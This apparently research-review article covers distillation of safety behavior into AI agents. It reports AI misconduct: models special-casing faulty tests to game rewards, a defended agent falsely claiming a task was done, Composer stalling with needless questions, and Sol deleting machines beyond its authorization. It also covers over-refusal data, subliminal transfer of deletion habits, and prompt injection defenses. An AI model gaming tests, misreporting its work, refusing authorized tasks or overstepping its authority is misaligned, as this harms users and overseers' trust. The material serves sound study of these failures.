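In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass the wrong test, a program has to special-case it by recognizing its input and returning the test's incorrect answer, which the researchers counted as cheating. Their system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and the model cheated 28% of the time.

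The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and kept an honest one if there was one. A language model judge and then a manual check removed the few cheats that had slipped through, leaving 146 honest solutions. The researchers then trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these solutions with the instruction to cheat deleted, which is context distillation with a bad prompt, and another copy with the instruction still in place. On new problems of the same kind, the first copy cheated significantly more often than the original model, and the second cheated less often.

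Mislabeled examples probably don't explain the result, because it also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked either the honest program or the special-cased one and no judge was needed. The filter would also have kept most of the problems that invite cheating, since even a problem on which the model cheats 90% of the time yields at least one honest solution in ten tries with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$. This counts against a reader's suggestion that the filter had dropped those problems and left only ones where talk of cheating doesn't lead to cheating.

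Azarbal and colleagues blame the reasoning that came before the code. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the test cases for half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them for 32%, and noted that one was wrong for 20%. In a problem about finding the smallest of three numbers, it wrote "I could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations" before writing a correct program. In another, it planned to satisfy the faulty test but wrote code that didn't. The filter kept both solutions because it checked only the final program.

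Training on honest examples can increase cheating. Suppose a model considers special-casing on 10% of problems and goes through with it 60% of the time, so that it cheats on 6% of problems. After training, it might consider special-casing on 50% of problems, because so many of the examples discuss the tests, but go through with it only 30% of the time, because all of the examples end honestly. It would then cheat on 15% of problems. If a model with the same 60% rate had considered special-casing on 90% of problems before training, its cheating would instead fall from 54% to the same 15%.

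Other OpenAI models trained on GPT-4o-mini's solutions followed this pattern. GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. Every model still cheated more than it did after training with the instruction included. Since the solutions affected other models, at least part of the influence must come from the visible text. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the solutions, and Azarbal later commented that some of the prompt's influence probably also passed in a hidden form. Training on the code without the reasoning would help separate the visible influence from the hidden one.

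The researchers tested only this kind of coding problem, and they don't think the mechanism explains why leading models cheat today. But an agent developer could still make the same mistake. Suppose the developer records cleanup runs under a product prompt that stresses speed, discards every run that lost data, and trains the agent on the remaining runs without that prompt. Those runs may contain remarks such as "checking the archive would take too long", and the agent could learn to think that way even when nobody has asked it to hurry.

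The benefits of a good prompt can likewise persist in filtered data. Kutasov and colleagues filtered both of their dilemma datasets for good conduct, but training on the one sampled with an instruction about good character lowered misalignment far more than training on the other.

### Training good answers into a permissive prompt

In the cheating experiment, the prompt used for sampling encouraged misbehavior more than the one used for training. Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. Their model answers under an instruction against some misbehavior, and is then trained on those answers as responses to a prompt that permits or requests it. They designed the method for training with a flawed reward. If a dishonest answer earns a high reward, the model is trained to give it after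 a prompt that allowed dishonesty, which should make it less likely to learn to be dishonest elsewhere. Rewarded honest answers train the model to be honest in spite of the prompt.

Write $c^-$ for an instruction against the misbehavior and $c^+$ for a prompt that permits it. Leaving the reward aside, deleting the instruction aims for

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\approx p(y\mid c^-,x),$$

while recontextualization with a permissive prompt aims for

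$$p_\theta(y\mid c^+,x)\approx p(y\mid c^-,x).$$

In the hard reset example, the teacher checks for unsaved work 95% of the time and the base model 30%. If a prompt telling the base model to hurry lowers its rate to 10%, and training shifts the log-odds of checking by the same amount under every prompt, a student trained with the rules deleted would check 95% of the time without a prompt and 83% when told to hurry. A student trained with the hurry prompt in place would check 95% of the time when told to hurry and nearly 99% without it. Real training may not shift behavior so evenly, and the larger shift could also make the student more over-cautious on safe tasks.

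The researchers tried the method in four settings:

| Task and model | What the flawed reward favored | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, GPT-4.1-mini | Keywords, length and other simple measures | Less gaming, and less than before training |
| Programming, GPT-4.1-mini | Passing three tests, one of them wrong | Less special-casing |
| Emails, Llama-3.1-8B | Lies missed by a detector that catches 70% | Fewer lies, and a higher reward when lies count as zero |
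| Chat answers, Qwen3-8B-Base | Flattery as well as quality | Less flattery, with equal quality |

The first setting shows that the contrast between the prompts matters. When the researchers used the same prompt for sampling and training, gaming increased, even if that prompt discouraged it. The email result is weaker evidence because the researchers later found that the method had interacted with a limit on the size of training updates, and that random training prompts worked about as well. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 omits the lie detector and lists a different fourth setting, in which models could overwrite the function that graded their code.

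Recontextualization can do worse than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model lied in 4.4% of answers after ordinary training and 6.0% after recontextualization. That gap could be chance, but recontextualization also earned a lower reward when lies were counted as zero, at 1.71 compared with 1.90. In the flattery setting, it scored about 2 points lower than ordinary training on following precise instructions. This makes sense because the method trains a model on answers that don't do what the prompt asks.

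When a developer removes the safety rules from the training prompt, it might help to replace them with an instruction that urges haste. Filters for careful runs are flawed and can pass a reckless run that happened to do no harm. If the developer simply deletes the rules, that run teaches the student to be reckless by default. If the training prompt urges haste, the student may learn to be reckless only when someone urges it, and the careful runs teach it to resist. Anthropic used an instruction to "stop at nothing" during training on a similar principle. However, the training prompts should not grant real permission, because the careful runs could then teach the agent to be over-cautious, for example by continuing to ask after the user has approved a deletion.

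The permissive prompt could also become a trigger. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reviews the evidence on a related method, inoculation prompting, in which developers request the bad behavior during training so that the model doesn't show it when it isn't requested. According to the review, the method gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, and sentences that resemble the training prompt can bring out the bad behavior even when they mean the opposite. A developer who trains with a prompt urging haste should therefore test the agent with similar sentences, including ones that urge care.

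### Deletion learned from safe tasks

In the cheating experiment, a reader could see the bad influence in the model's reasoning. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether an agent can inherit a dangerous habit from text that shows no sign of it. They trained a teacher model to favor deletion, then had it write short plans for safe tasks, such as listing a directory or recording test results. They discarded every plan that contained a word for deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained a student model on the rest. Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B.

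The test had 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity, where the agent could choose a destructive tool or a milder one. In a second version, the agent worked for up to eight turns in a simulated environment that executed its commands, and it could look things up before acting.

| Model | Destructive first, single plan | Destructive first, several turns | Runs that destroyed something |
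|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained to prefer reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The teachers wrote much shorter plans than the original model, and their students learned to commit to an action at once. This accounts for some of the increase in the single-plan test, independent of any preference for deletion. The effect mostly disappeared when the agents could investigate first, but the student of the biased teacher was still 20 points more likely to choose a destructive action first than the student of the reversible teacher.

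The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three students trained in the same way from different random seeds made destructive choices in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of single-plan trials. The study's abstract for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference gave a deletion rate of 100% against a baseline of 5%, but the first evaluation used only 20 tasks. In a more realistic test with real shell commands, a student trained to inherit a different habit, giving every user full access to files, did so first in only 2 of 26 tasks. When the prompt explicitly forbade destruction, students broke the rule in 0–3% of trials in nearly every condition.

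Dang and colleagues could not find what transmitted the preference. A second language model, told to flag any hint of disposal, removed only 1 of 1,200 plans, and the effect did not fall. On shared prompts, the biased teacher's remaining plans used less consequential tools than the reversible teacher's did, so a student that copied those visible choices would have become more cautious.

The filter itself may transmit the preference. It removed 39–84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the other teachers', and for some prompts it left no plans at all. The student could learn something from these gaps that no check of individual plans would detect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters the filter kept most of the plans and the preference still transferred.

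### When teacher and student share a starting model

Researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning. In the best-known example, a model told to love owls (the teacher) writes sequences of numbers, and a copy of the same model trained on those numbers (the student) comes to prefer owls too. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's system prompt works largely like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Adding a model's own vector helped it predict text it had written under the prompt, but helped less reliably with another model's text, which would explain why the transfer usually fails between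 different models.

More recent work shows that this is a matter of degree. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models that differed in their initial weights, training data, size or design. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to favor the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median increase in its probability among them was 35.3 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different order of training data, only 19% of students did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested letter counting in much larger models. A student built on the teacher's own model improved after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but one built on a different model did not, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

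Text with ordinary meaning can pass more from one model to another than numbers can. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes earlier work in which a prompted teacher passed on a sentiment across model families through ordinary instruction data, even after the researchers paraphrased the whole dataset. In the deletion study, a Qwen student of the biased Llama teacher made destructive choices in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. But the control students were all Llama models, so the increase may come from training on short plans rather than from the teacher's bias.

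Hidden transfer is strongest when the teacher and student are the same model, as they are in context distillation. On-policy training doesn't prevent it. Tang and colleagues found that preferences also passed to the student when it wrote the text and the teacher only scored it, and in fewer training steps. A developer who trains on careful trajectories from another company's model should expect less hidden transfer, whether good or bad.

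### Could hidden care transfer too?

A student might learn more care from a careful teacher than the teacher's demonstrations show. There is much stronger evidence that flaws can transfer this way. Besides the deletion study, *Mechanist* (2026) trained a student only on safe answers from an unsafe teacher. The student gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions about laboratory safety, compared with 18.3% for a student of a regular teacher. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the teacher had a system prompt telling it to be evil and wrote only numbers. As the amount of data grew, the student's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.0% to 33.7%. That teacher got its trait from a prompt, as a teacher prompted with a rulebook does, whereas Dang and colleagues trained the preference for deletion into their teacher.

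The closest result on care in agents comes from the deletion study's reversible teacher. On tasks where deletion was the right choice, its student chose a reversible action in 82.7% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the original model. The student was therefore over-cautious on these tasks. The result is at most a hint that care can transfer in hidden form, because the filter removed only destructive actions and the student may simply have imitated the reversible ones it saw.

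If hidden transfer works mainly through a fixed push, it might carry general wariness better than a rule with conditions. A rulebook that requires approval for changes to a live database, but not to a test database, might then make the student hesitant about both. In the deletion study, a teacher that learned to destroy things only after a trigger phrase passed none of that behavior to its students. This fits the idea, although the teacher's own habit was also weaker.

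To test for hidden care directly, a developer could have the prompted model work through tasks that contain no hazards, then discard every run with a visible check, question or warning. The developer would train one group of students on the remaining runs and another on runs from a teacher with an equally long prompt about something unrelated, such as formatting, then test both groups on held-out hazards. Each group would need many students, given how much those in the deletion study varied. If harm rates within each group had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the developer would need about 16 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point benefit. Testing the students on harmless versions of the same tasks would show whether any added care was useful or only made them hesitate.

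## When trained caution becomes excessive: Llama 2 and defended tool-using agents

A model trained to be cautious about dangerous requests can become cautious about safe ones too. This happened with Llama 2, which Meta trained using context distillation with safety prompts, and with agents trained to resist malicious instructions. An operations agent with the same fault would interrupt routine cleanups to ask for permission it already had. Neither case involved a rulebook for servers, so the lessons for an operations agent are inferences.

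### Llama 2's safety preprompts

Meta released the chat version of Llama 2 in July 2023. Its safety training combined fine-tuning on safe example answers, reinforcement learning and context distillation. Distillation quickly improved the model's answers to difficult requests, and reinforcement learning then refined them.

Annotators wrote adversarial requests designed to draw out unsafe answers. Meta put a short safety prompt, called a preprompt, before these requests and recorded the model's answers. It then fine-tuned the same model to give those answers without the preprompt. Meta generated the preprompts from templates and adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". One reads "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and another warns the model that the user's question is unsafe.

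More specific preprompts named a category of risk, such as criminal content, and outlined how to answer. The model was to deal with any immediate danger, refuse, suggest legal alternatives and invite the user to refine the request. Meta's safety reward model, trained on human comparisons of responses, scored answers written with these preprompts higher than answers written with generic ones.

On ordinary requests, distillation made answers worse and led to more false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial ones. Even there, it could make good answers worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without distillation, the model explained that the symbol came from the cartoonist Thomas Nast, but with it, the model lectured the user about political stereotypes and never explained the symbol.

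Meta therefore let the safety reward model choose between the two answers to each request. If $r$ is the safety score, $y_0$ the ordinary answer and $y_c$ the answer written with a preprompt, Meta trained on $y_c$ only when

$$r(x,y_c)>r(x,y_0).$$

This kept the improvement on requests the model handled badly and limited the damage elsewhere. But a useless answer can score higher on safety than a helpful one. In a separate experiment, Meta asked models to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invited her out for a slice. A model trained without safety data played along, and its reply scored 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. A model trained on all the safety data said it was inappropriate to discuss pizza preferences in a professional setting. Its reply scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness, so a rule that compared only safety scores would have picked the refusal.

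Meta avoided many cases of excessive caution in Llama 2 by restricting distillation to adversarial requests. Agent developers can't separate tasks as easily, because the same request can often lead to either a safe cleanup or a dangerous one. They would have to score each run for both safety and usefulness.

### How much caution stayed in the weights

Meta gave examples of the errors that distillation caused but did not report how often they occurred. It did measure the effect of safety data in general, by increasing the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000 while keeping about 900,000 examples of helpful behavior. The average helpfulness score stayed level. False refusals of ordinary requests rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. On 210 harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a request for a "Christmas crack" (a candy) recipe, false refusals rose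 from 15% to 27%, so a test on ordinary requests alone would have missed most of the problem.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. For example, it contrasts killing a Python process with killing a person, a distinction that a server agent also has to make. The paper tests the largest Llama 2 chat model on these questions, with and without its original safety prompt, and compares it with a Mistral model that almost never refused. A partial refusal is one that also answers at least part of the question.

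| Model | Safety prompt | Full refusals | Partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | Yes | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, 70B | No | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral, 7B | Yes | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Mistral, 7B | No | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Much of Llama 2's caution was in its weights, since it refused more safe questions without a safety prompt than Mistral did with one. Adding the prompt doubled the share of these questions that it refused at least partly, from 29.6% to 59.6%. This resembles the earlier constructed example, where applying rules through both the weights and the prompt led to more needless questions. However, Llama 2 had three kinds of safety training, and these figures don't show how much of its caution came from context distillation. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after this and other criticism.

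### Why refusals spread

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also link refusal to the harmless words in them. For example, a request for help breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents could link refusal to "office", "cabinet" and "documents". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove only the harmful part. An uncensored version of Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the training also included benign examples, it still refused 71%.

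They then paired the harmless versions with helpful answers as training data, and compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general-purpose ones. The safety-trained model refused 95.75% of grade-school mathematics problems with the general-purpose data and 0.99% with the matched data. On a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals fell from 99.85% to 59.21%, though the model had refused only 16.83% before safety training. The matched data also made the model slightly less safe, with 7.95% of harmful requests succeeding in one test, compared with 1.36% with the general-purpose data.

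These were chat models, and the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Still, the result may explain why the 50,000 benign runs in the *AgentDoG 1.5* mixture didn't protect the agent's performance on benign tasks. Perhaps too few resembled the dangerous tasks.

### Agents that leave authorized tasks unfinished

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow it instead of the user's request. Developers can train models to resist these attacks, but Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found in *RAISED* that the training can also stop agents from following legitimate instructions.

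In one task, a user asked an agent to change an account password and to finish the job without further help. The service emailed a verification code to an inbox that the agent could read. The original model read the code and changed the password, but the defended model stopped and asked the user for the code.

The researchers tested ordinary fine-tuning and SecAlign++, an established defense that uses preference training to teach the model to favor its answer to the user's request over its answer to the injected instruction. Of seven tasks that the original Gemma model completed, the fine-tuned model completed none and the SecAlign++ model completed three. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate the failure, so the counts don't show how common it is.

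Some failures were worse than needless questions, because an operator can answer a question but may not notice a false report. When an error message named the correct record to release, the fine-tuned model released nothing and claimed to have finished.

Dhouib and colleagues attribute the failure to training that repeatedly penalizes the model for following malicious instructions in tool outputs but rarely rewards it for following legitimate ones. If 990 of 1,000 instructions in the training data are attacks, a model that ignores them all is right 99% of the time, so training does little to teach it to tell the two kinds apart. Training runs made with a safety rulebook could create the same shortcut if nearly every run that involved a backup ended in a question to the user.

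The caution can also spread beyond tool outputs. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested a Llama-3-8B model trained with SecAlign, an earlier version of the same defense, on 97 benign agent tasks. The model refused at the first step in 47.4% of them, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Distrust of tool outputs can't explain these refusals, because the model hadn't read any yet. A newer version of the defense, on Llama-3.1-8B, caused no first-step refusals, so a refusal rate this high is avoidable.

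### Teaching an agent to ignore an attack

Dhouib and colleagues propose RAISED, which reverses the usual arrangement in context distillation by giving the extra text, an attack, to the student instead of the teacher. The student is trained to act as if the attack were absent. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with no safety prompt, so the student learns the model's own clean behavior rather than the effect of a prompt.

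The frozen model first creates its own training tasks. It writes a small simulated world, three to six tools, a user request and a program that checks whether the task is complete. The researchers steer it toward tasks in which the agent must act on something it learns from a tool:

- A tool output reveals a step that the request didn't mention, such as entering a code.
- An error message explains how to recover, for example by naming the correct record.
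- An action seems to finish the job but returns a result such as "pending", so the agent has more to do.

For tasks of the first kind, the generator is told 30% of the time to word the legitimate guidance like an attack, so that the student can't rely on wording alone. The generator is also sometimes told to leave out a value that the student can't get from the request or the tools. The student should then do as much as it can, ask the user for the value, and finish once the user provides it.

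The frozen model next attempts each task, and the researchers keep the successful runs. In a separate call, it writes attacks and inserts them into some of the tool outputs. The student then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big),$$

where $\tau$ is a recorded run, $q_i$ is the teacher's prediction for token $i$ in the clean run, and $h_i'$ is everything the student has read up to that point. About half the time, $h_i'$ includes the attacks. The clean half keeps the student close to the original model, and the other half teaches it to continue as if the attacks weren't there. Legitimate guidance stays in the context in both cases, so the student can still learn to use it.

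### What the method preserved

The table shows results for Gemma on two tests of tool-using agents.

| Test and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, original | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| AgentDojo, SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo, RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn, original | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
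| AgentDyn, SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn, RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

Both methods stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, but RAISED lowered ordinary task completion by 1 point and SecAlign++ lowered it by 7. On AgentDyn, SecAlign++ lowered it by 16 points. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a likely reason for the larger drop. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, so a defense can score well there by ignoring every instruction it encounters. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require such changes and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before checkout.

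The effect of SecAlign++ on performance depends on the model and the task. With Nvidia's Nemotron model, it didn't lower task completion on AgentDojo, and with Gemma it raised the score on a set of workplace tasks from 55.9% to 66.0%. All these results concern fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to the defended model.

Dhouib and colleagues also used 500 ordinary questions, with no tools or attacks, to measure how far each kind of training moved Gemma from its original behavior. Each method used the same 5,000 runs and 313 training steps. Forward KL from the original model averaged 0.044 per token after fine-tuning, 0.029 after preference training and 0.0010 after self-distillation. Reverse KL was 0.055, 0.030 and 0.0010, respectively. Self-distillation's smaller drift is expected, because it trains the model to stay close to its original predictions. The researchers do not claim that this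 drift causes the unfinished tasks.

Another experiment separates the effect of the training method from that of the tasks. Some models were trained on the self-generated tasks and others on Glaive, a public set of tool-use conversations. Attacks succeeded at most 2.3% of the time in every trained condition below.

| Training data | Method | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
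| None | Original model | 84.5% | 61.7% |
| Glaive | Fine-tuning | 73.2% | 17.5% |
| Glaive | Preference training | 79.1% | 48.6% |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 55.5% |
| Self-generated | Preference training | 82.2% | 55.6% |
| Self-generated | Self-distillation | 83.5% | 60.0% |

The self-generated tasks helped under both methods. When the researchers stopped steering the generator toward particular kinds of task, completion after self-distillation fell to 80.8% and 56.7%, close to the Glaive results. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing tasks that exercise the behavior at risk.

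RAISED would not make a reckless agent careful. If the original model deletes `old_dumps` without asking, the student will learn to do the same. A developer distilling a rulebook can use RAISED's choice of tasks, but still needs a prompted teacher to demonstrate caution.

### When asking costs nothing

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent ask too often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Composer made fewer and fewer edits until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

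Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward for asking was never lower than the reward for editing, even when the request was clear. This amounts to setting $k$, the burden of a question, to zero in the earlier rule that an agent should ask when $pL>k$, so any risk at all justifies a question.

This was reinforcement learning rather than distillation, but filtering recorded runs can create a similar bias. Suppose a teacher asks a needless question in 30% of its runs on a harmless task. If all of those runs pass the safety filter but only 60% of the others do, runs with needless questions will make up $0.30/(0.30+0.70\times0.60)\approx42\%$ of the training data. The student may then ask needless questions more often than its teacher.

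### Matched cases and a score for needless stops

A cautious training set therefore needs cases in which the agent should act at once, and they should closely resemble the cases in which it should stop. The disk cleanup already has such a pair, with and without the user's approval to delete `old_dumps`. The verification code suggests a third version, in which the agent can log in to the archive server and compare the copies itself, and should do so instead of asking the user whether they exist. If the prompted teacher asks needless questions in this version or the one with approval, the developer should discard those runs, or the student will learn to ask them.

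The developer also needs to measure needless stops, because a low rate of harm doesn't reveal them. In *AgentBoundary*, GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. A lack of ability doesn't explain all such failures. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the authorized tasks and blocked 97.4% of the unauthorized ones, while an uncensored version completed 90.2% and blocked 66.4%.

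Training on both kinds of error can improve this balance. The researchers trained a separate model to revise an agent's reasoning just before it acts, using examples that corrected unsafe actions and needless refusals but left good reasoning unchanged. With this model, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the risky-looking authorized tasks and still blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking unauthorized ones. An untrained model in the same role raised completion to 46.7%, but blocking fell to 87.6%.

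*AgentBoundary* counts an over-refusal when an agent fails an authorized task because it refused, stopped or avoided a necessary step, even though it had a safe way to continue. This excludes ordinary mistakes, but it also excludes needless questions if the user answers them and the agent then finishes the task. With a scripted user who approves every proposal, the count would miss most of an agent's over-caution. Developers should therefore also count questions the agent could have answered from its context or with its tools.

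It helps to score matched tasks in pairs, giving credit only when the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always asks then scores zero, as does one that never asks. Suppose an agent asks in 95% of the cleanups that require a question and in 40% of those that don't. If the two outcomes are independent, it handles both correctly in $0.95\times0.60=57\%$ of pairs.

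## Coding agents and destructive commands: what developers have reported

No developer seems to have published an account of distilling an operations rulebook into an agent. The nearest case is from OpenAI. It gave its earlier coding agents extra cautionary instructions, then in July 2026 released GPT-5.6, which it had trained to protect users' data without them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach this kind of care to an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, but does not say how it taught GPT-5.6. The results therefore can't show how well context distillation works, though they do concern the behavior it is meant to produce, in agents that people use on real files and servers.

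### Rewarding an agent for keeping a user's edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made to the project during the task. It also warns that ordinary requests like "clean the folder" can lead to commands such as `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

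During reinforcement learning, a second model played a user who made conflicting edits in the middle of the agent's runs, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't revert them. This avoids two problems that distillation has with rare hazards. The simulated user creates the conflict on purpose, so training doesn't depend on one arising by chance. The reward depends on what happens to the edits, so training doesn't need a teacher that already handles the conflict well. A developer distilling a rulebook could add the same simulated user to the teacher's tasks.

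But an agent can earn this reward just by learning to leave unfamiliar edits in place, without learning anything about backups or running processes. If no simulated user ever wants the edits undone, the agent may also become reluctant to undo them on request.

OpenAI changed the prompt at the same time. New instructions in Codex CLI, the command-line version of its coding agent, told the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before going on. When a developer makes two changes together, a better score doesn't show which of them worked. Suppose that an old model with its old prompt preserves the user's edits in 70% of runs, and a new model with a new prompt does so in 90%:

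| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | ? |
| New model | ? | 90% |

If the new model scores 88% with the old prompt and the old model scores 72% with the new one, training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. If the scores are reversed, the prompt does. If both are 70%, neither change helps without the other, perhaps because training taught the model to follow the new instruction. The missing scores matter because a company that builds its own agent on the new model may not use the new prompt.

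### Replacing the prompt with training

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tested and deployed earlier models with additional prompting to stop them from overwriting data. It trained the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna, from most to least capable) to avoid overwriting data even without "extra cautious prompting", while working more independently.

The test places a user's changes and data in the agent's working environment. One score counts the runs in which the agent leaves them intact, and the other counts the runs in which it also completes the task correctly.

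| Model | Data preserved | Data preserved and task correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If GPT-5.5 had its cautionary prompt in this test, as earlier models did, the first two rows compare an older prompted model with a newer trained one. Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the card, Zvi calls this "a scary place to see performance going backwards" but approves of building the protection into the model. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so the gap could also be partly chance.

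Retention can't be calculated from these scores. That would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score before this training, both with and without the prompt.

The two models tie on the combined score because Sol completed 53% of the tasks in which it preserved the data, compared with 50% for the other model. A higher completion rate can therefore hide a loss of caution in the combined score. The score is still useful because an agent that stops whenever it sees someone else's edits would score low.

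OpenAI trained some kinds of caution into the weights, but the prompt still contains its rules for when an agent operating a computer must ask for confirmation. OpenAI trains the model to follow whatever confirmation policy is in the prompt, so that it can update the policy quickly when a problem appears and other developers can write their own. The same division would make sense for a server agent. Training could teach it not to overwrite other people's work, which is a good habit nearly everywhere, and the prompt could list the changes that need a manager's approval, since those differ from company to company.

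### The deleted home directories

Soon after GPT-5.6 came out, users began to report lost data. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, collected several of their posts. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, wrote that Sol had accidentally deleted almost all the files on a Mac. Another developer reported losing an entire production database, and a third lost files but had backups. 李 notes that a handful of such posts can't establish that the model was the only cause.

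The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's explanation that, in a small number of cases, the model tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, and accidentally deleted the directory itself. This happened when users had turned on full access mode and the agent was running without a sandbox. On a user's own computer, Codex's default sandbox lets the agent edit only files in the current project, which should block such a command.

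An agent could accidentally delete a user's files while cleaning up after a test. To avoid touching the user's settings, it might set `$HOME` to a temporary folder, run the test, and then delete `$HOME`. If the delete command runs in a new shell, `$HOME` points to the user's home folder again, and the command deletes the user's documents, settings and projects.

OpenAI called this "an honest mistake", which is different from recklessness. An agent that mistakes a home directory for its own temporary folder has no reason to ask for confirmation. The earlier rule that an agent should ask when $pL>k$ doesn't help, because it depends on the agent's own estimate of $p$, the chance of a loss, which here would be almost zero. A prompted teacher could make the same mistake, so a model distilled from it might retain the teacher's behavior perfectly and still delete home directories.

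Precautions that don't depend on the agent suspecting a problem are more likely to help. The agent could give temporary folders their own variable, and have each delete command first check the full path and stop if it is a home directory. The check has to be part of the delete command because if the agent prints `$HOME` in the shell where it changed the variable, it will see the temporary folder, and the deletion in the next shell will still go wrong. Distillation may teach routine precautions like these fairly well.

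OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly in its chain of thought than GPT-5.5 does, which makes deliberate deletions easier for a monitor to catch. But a monitor can still miss accidental ones, because a plan to remove a temporary folder looks harmless. To catch those, it would have to check the path that the command will actually delete.

OpenAI responded mostly with protections outside the model. It said it was revising its developer documentation, steering users toward safer permission modes, and adding further safeguards. A sandbox works whether the agent is careless or mistaken, but it can't protect uncommitted work in the project the agent is allowed to edit.

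### Deletions the user did not authorize

In another incident, during OpenAI's internal use, Sol acted carelessly. A user had authorized it to delete three remote virtual machines. Sol looked for their names in one place and didn't find them. It then chose three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might be gone.

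Safety rulebooks are written to prevent this kind of behavior. The mismatch between the names was visible to Sol, and a rule to stay in scope or to ask before an irreversible step would have applied. A sandbox on the user's computer wouldn't have helped, because the job required access to remote machines. OpenAI attributes such behavior to the model's eagerness to finish the task and to a reading of its instructions that permits anything not clearly prohibited.

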